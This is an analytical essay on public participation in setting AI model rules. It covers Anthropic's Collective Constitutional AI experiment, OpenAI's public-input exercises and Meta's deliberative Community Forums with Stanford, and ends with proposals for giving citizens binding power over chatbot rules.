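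In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) sought public input on an AI model's rules from 1,002 American adults. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that had also worked with OpenAI on public input. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the survey company could not supply the data. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this screening had produced poor data. The screening was practical, but it excluded people who have never taken an interest in chatbots and may still be affected by them.

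Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. The organisers provided 21 example statements to start with, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they judged irrelevant. They also left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair technical reason, but whether a chatbot should inform on its users is also a moral question, and participants might have had strong views on it.

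Software then sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and the organisers ranked statements by their support across both groups. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. If 95% of one group agreed but only half of the other, the score was below 0.5. The method protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but as a result the constitution contains little guidance on questions that divide people.

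Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers went down the ranking until the public's version also had 95. They wanted the two documents to be similar in length because they thought this would make training more likely to work.

One of the successful statements was "AI should be respectful". Training required principles that compare answers, so the organisers changed it to "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model could then compare two draft replies to a rude question and favour the more polite one. This small change turned a requirement into a preference, because the model could favour an insulting reply if the other was worse. Where several people had made much the same point, the organisers merged their statements by hand.

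About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two scored about equally well on a broad knowledge test (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public's model matched the opinions of every American political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Yet it was more likely to answer contentious factual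 questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These results show that a company can train a competent model on principles the public chose, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model follows those principles. A sample of Americans also cannot settle the rules for a product used worldwide, for the reasons Sloane and colleagues give in their argument about scale.

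### What reached Claude

The public's model was only an experiment, but Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, a family of models released in March 2024, reports that the company added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution. The principle encourages respect for disability rights. One principle is a very small part of a constitution, but it went into a model that people used, and anyone can trace its source.

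In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, also called a constitution, that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. Anthropic's staff wrote it. When the company announced it, it mentioned feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but no public input comparable to the 2023 vote.

One objection is that people affected by a constitution should have some part in making it. Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had already reported a growing consensus that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how their models behave. By that standard the new constitution was a step back, because a few employees and advisers they chose settled questions that affect millions of users.

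Anthropic argues that publication invites scrutiny, and it hopes that a community of outside critics will form to examine such documents. OpenAI similarly argues that publishing its Model Spec helps people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intended. Publication is useful because people need to see a rule before they can argue with it. But critics can only comment, and Anthropic is free to ignore them. On Arnstein's ladder, publication counts as informing, or as consultation if the company asks for replies.

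A better defence is that a vote on one-line statements could not have produced this kind of document. Much of the difficulty in guiding a model is deciding what it should do when good principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve those conflicts. Anthropic had reason to want experienced drafters, but it could still have asked a citizens' jury to deliberate on a few of the hardest conflicts and published a response to each of the jury's recommendations.

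### Research on method or a share in decisions?

The four tests give quite different results for the three public exercises.

| | Democratic Inputs (OpenAI) | Collective alignment study (OpenAI) | Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | OpenAI offered eight; teams could add others | OpenAI chose every prompt | Organisers set the subject; participants could add statements |
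| Who took part? | At least 500 people per project, under the grant terms | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries | 1,002 Americans who already knew of generative AI |
| Who decided? | OpenAI, since no result was binding | OpenAI staff | Voters, within the organisers' limits, for the experiment; Anthropic for Claude |
| What changed? | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work | Some wording in the Model Spec | An experimental model and one principle for Claude 3 |

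The public had more control over the rules of Anthropic's experimental model, which had no customers, than over those of OpenAI's widely used product. Votes largely determined the principles of Anthropic's model. OpenAI's participants commented on the rules, but its staff chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to do about them.

None of the three exercises was participation-washing when it took place. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that the grant results would not bind it, and in 2025 it published the changes it had declined to make, along with the limits of its method. Anthropic's case is slightly less clear-cut. Participants read in the instructions that their principles would help to train a chatbot, which was true, and that the researchers wanted "their AI" to reflect the public's values. Some could reasonably have thought that this meant Claude, but Huang and colleagues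 state plainly in their paper that they trained a separate model.

OpenAI's broader claims are harder to defend. In 2023 it wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". In March 2026 it described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Yet in October, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries itself. A survey that staff may overrule does not keep humanity in control, and if OpenAI continues to say that it does, the charge of participation-washing will be fair.

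## What did Meta do with its Community Forums, and why do companies stop at consultation?

Meta has put more effort into discussion than OpenAI did in its collective alignment study, where participants never heard from one another. Since 2022 Meta has held a series of Community Forums, most of them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which members of the public read a briefing, discuss how a technology should work and question experts before giving their views. The forums are better evidence of considered public opinion than an ordinary survey. But Meta did not commit to any particular response, and it describes most of the changes it credits to the forums too vaguely for an outsider to check.

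### How a Deliberative Poll works

The forums use Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin, the lab's director, developed in the late 1980s. Organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the publication Democracy Technologies. A polling firm first surveys a sample of the population. The organisers then invite some of the people who express interest and keep others as a control group. Those who attend receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small groups, question a panel of experts with competing views, and take the survey again. The control group only takes the two surveys. If the two groups' opinions change by the same amount, the event probably did not cause the change.

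Meta's first forum on generative AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 5,500 were interested, Stanford invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups.

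Participants met by video for about three hours on each of the two days, in groups of roughly ten. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who had said nothing. The reporter from Democracy Technologies saw some substantive discussion but also long silences, because many participants did not realise they could end their turn early.

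Meta had a large say in the agenda. It picked the four countries, and its generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with Stanford. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Participants rated 38 prepared proposals on how chatbots should behave, and they contributed to the agenda only by writing questions for the experts.

### What participants wanted

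Participants cared a great deal about being told what a chatbot was doing. The table, based on Chang and colleagues' results, gives the percentage in favour of six proposals before and after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
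| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

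Some of these increases are smaller than they look. Fewer people answered "don't know" the second time, so support could rise without any opponents becoming supporters. For example, American support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship rose by five percentage points, but the average rating rose only from 7.50 to 7.55 out of 10.

In October 2024 Meta and Stanford held a second forum on generative AI, about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. In the forum, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to remember users' behaviour only if users opted in, and to be open about the tasks they complete. Participants favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, but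 preferred that agents tell users when they are doing this.

Two more forums followed in November 2025. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to medical and financial tasks if the user had to approve the final step. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026, with more companies.

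The second November forum was about AI wearables, such as glasses that can record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that among the 319 American participants, opposition to glasses that automatically select what to capture rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%.

### Did the forums win people over?

Meta makes AI products, so it had an obvious interest in people leaving its weekend forums with a better opinion of AI, and they did. During the 2023 forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the share also rose in the other three countries. In 2024 it rose by more than eight points in every country except South Africa. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71% in 2023. A columnist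 for the advertising trade publication MediaPost suggested in *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* that the industry could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology through advertising campaigns.

The control groups were supposed to settle this kind of doubt, and they do help with the proposals. For example, American participants' average rating of the proposal to use past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.97 points on a ten-point scale, but the control group's also fell, by 0.37, so the forum accounts for a drop of about 0.6. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries and found statistically significant differences in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. The discussions therefore did change some opinions, most often in Spain (11 proposals) and least often in the United States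 (four), but most proposals show no clear sign of a change in the average.

The forum and control groups were not perfectly matched. About 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed their second survey, and people willing to give up a weekend may differ from those who only had to fill in a survey. German participants already disagreed with their control group on 13 proposals before the event. They were also more hostile to romantic chatbots at the start, by more than a point, so their later softening may partly be a drift back towards the average.

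Chang and colleagues compared how participants and control groups rated the proposals, but not their general opinion of AI. Their comparison therefore does not show whether the forum caused the favourable shift in opinion that worries critics. Stanford surveyed the control groups twice, and if it asked them about their general opinion of AI both times, publishing their answers could settle the question.

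Still, participants' views often changed in ways that would not help a company sell to them. They became less willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them, and the share of American participants who believed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%. At the wearables forum, participants turned against always-on recording. These changes look more like learning than salesmanship, but they don't rule out subtler influence, and 20% of the Americans at the wearables forum agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to sway the group. The wider American public has not warmed to AI as a result of the forums either. When the wearables forum began, only 38% of its participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, 12 points fewer than at the start of the 2023 forum.

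Other researchers now use the results. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the American part of the 2023 forum, along with three other Stanford polls, as a standard for judging how language models influence their users' opinions. It treats influence as more acceptable if it resembles the effect of informed discussion. Any slant in the briefings would carry over into the standard, so their balance matters more.

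### What Meta says it changed

Meta announced the 2023 forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) with a modest promise that its decisions should be "informed by people and experts from around the world". There was no agreement on what would follow, and Democracy Technologies found some participants unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to the results.

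In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says the forum's results guided features that tell users what an AI system is doing, such as notifications, informed its strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped a team decide that agents should have a more neutral style by default. These effects are plausible and fit what participants said. But Meta doesn't give dates, name the products or describe what it had planned before the forum, so outsiders can't tell whether participants changed Meta's plans or agreed with them.

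Meta also leaves out the clearest result on relationships, which is that over 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. It does not explain whether it accepted this, rejected it or thought it applied only to some products. A company may have good reasons to refuse, but Meta could have explained its decision, as OpenAI did when it turned down tailored political content.

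Meta's first summary of the results was more favorable than Stanford's data supported. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote for Meta that the discussions increased support for letting chatbots use past conversations if people are informed. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany, and Spain was the only country where participants moved significantly more than the control group. She also wrote that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions. That number matches the improvement in German participants' answers to a quiz question about chatbot "hallucinations", and no country's support for any proposal changed that much. These look like careless errors, but both made the forum seem more persuasive than it was.

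Meta is more specific about an earlier forum, on bullying in its virtual-reality worlds. It says the forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a speech-detection tool for people who build public worlds on its Horizon platform. Anyone can check whether the tool exists, but they have to rely on Meta's account of the forum's role.

After the 2024 forum, Meta and Stanford acknowledged that they needed to report back better. According to the lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta would publish more about how it used the results and support independent researchers who wanted to study the data, and Stanford would hold calls to tell participants from every past forum about Meta's response. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, also updated in March 2026, lists the findings and no changes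 that the company made because of them. The same is true of Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Only four months had passed since the industry forum by then, but 17 had passed since the 2024 forum.

The forums are consultations, and Meta has mostly described them that way. The boldest claim came from Stanford, which wrote that the Industry-Wide Forum put "everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". Participants discussed AI agents, but the six companies kept the power to decide. If the companies repeat Stanford's claim without showing what participants decided, it will be fair to accuse them of participation-washing.

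### Why companies keep the decision

Companies were already stopping at consultation before Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their exercises on generative AI. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They found that companies took a piecemeal approach to participation, which gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. The researchers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, recruited interviewees partly from their own contacts and people known to be interested in the subject. If anything, this should have led them to the companies' enthusiasts for participation, which makes the finding more striking. But 12 interviews cannot show how common the pattern was.

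The interviewees described five obstacles. Participation is expensive and takes a lot of staff time. Within a company it is "atomised", with scattered efforts instead of a shared programme. Staff worry about exploiting the people they involve. Companies have no incentive to be open about what they do. It is also hard to consult people about a technology with no clear context, especially general-purpose models.

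The evidence since then suggests that some of these obstacles have shrunk. Software that moderates discussions makes it cheaper to hold hundreds of them at once, and Meta now has a regular programme with its own staff and an outside partner. It has also published more than companies had much incentive to in 2022. The lack of context is still an obstacle. Meta says it deliberately asked about general principles in 2023 so that the answers would apply to many products over time. But a company can easily claim credit for following a general principle, and it is hard for anyone to show that it hasn't.

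Participation has become cheaper and better organised, yet participants have gained no more power. The five obstacles explain why companies did little participation, but not why they keep the final decision when they do a lot of it. A simpler explanation is that companies would give up control over products they are competing to improve if they bound themselves to the results, while consultation brings them useful information and some goodwill and leaves them in control. No law requires them to go beyond consultation.

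Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can choose to bind itself on a narrow class of decisions and keep control of the rest. Meta set up the board in 2020 and funds it through an irrevocable trust. The board rules on whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms, and Meta has pledged to obey unless doing so would break the law. On other matters the board only makes recommendations. In 2023 it recommended suspending the account of Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, who had posted threats of violence against his opponents, and Meta declined. The board's members are experts and public figures, not a cross-section of the public.

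### Ways to hand over power

A company could start by announcing, before the forum, a rule for how it will respond to the results. Suppose Meta had promised in 2023 to adopt any proposal that won at least 70% support in all four countries after discussion, or else to explain its refusal within six months. By Chang and colleagues' figures, only four proposals would have qualified. Two would have let chatbots use past conversations if users were informed, and one of these also gave users a right to delete the history. Another would have had informational chatbots put consistent answers ahead of edgy ones. The fourth would have limited chatbots to friendly companionship. Meta would still have made the final decisions, but it would have had to either adopt the limit that ruled out romance or explain why it refused.

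More ambitious schemes would go beyond a single forum. The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades organisations by how far they have transferred decisions to a democratic process. It could show when a company advertises shared power but only collects opinions, as Arnstein's ladder does for public programmes. But a company can ignore a poor grade, and two proposals from 2026 would therefore create new institutions. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, while the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang support a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

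Critics can reasonably doubt whether ordinary people know enough to make binding rules. After the wearables forum, only 13% of American participants could correctly say what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. This is a strong argument against letting a citizens' panel write technical specifications, but a weaker one against letting it decide whether users may delete their chat history, which depends mainly on what people value. The panel could choose between options that engineers had drafted and costed, much as a jury reaches a verdict without investigating the crime.

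Representativeness is a harder problem. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed in 2023 took part in the forum, and YouGov draws on panels that people choose to join. Its weighting can correct for age or education, but not for every way volunteers differ from other people. A global assembly would face this problem in every country and would also have to decide how much say each country gets. An advisory body can tolerate some unrepresentativeness because others can correct for it. A body with binding power would need a much better sample, which means paying people properly and pursuing those who refuse. Even with an imperfect sample, it would resemble the public more than the staff who write model rules now.

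The main objections to an assembly that meets once are its cost and slowness. Stanford published its analysis of the October 2023 forum the following April, and companies may release several models in that time. A standing council with its own staff could respond faster, but its members might grow close to the companies they deal with, and fewer people would be able or willing to serve for long. Rotating the members would help keep them independent but make it harder for them to build up knowledge. The sensible compromise is to let the public decide a few slow-moving questions, such as those about romantic companions and memory, and leave the rest to companies.

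If a law forced American companies to adopt a council's rules, they could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. They would argue that a chatbot's rules reflect their own editorial choices. This is the most serious legal objection to a council with statutory power, and it would be strongest against rules about political opinions or offensive content. A rule requiring companies to disclose what a chatbot remembers might be easier to defend. A company that agreed by contract to follow a council's decisions would largely avoid this objection, but it would probably agree only if it expected to find those decisions acceptable.

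The last objection is that elected governments should make these decisions, because voters can remove a government but not a randomly chosen assembly. This seems right for questions of rights and safety, and a company should not be able to avoid a law by pointing to its own citizens' panel. But legislatures will never settle every detail of how a chatbot behaves, and someone has to decide what they leave open. Many people may not want governments to do it. Only 39% of Americans at the wearables forum thought governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public, though just 24% wanted companies to.

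Deliberation can also help legislators. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, Stanford asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions. If an assembly like this advised a legislature, the decision would stay with people voters can remove. The assembly would have no more formal power than Meta's participants, but the public could see what legislators did with its advice and vote accordingly.
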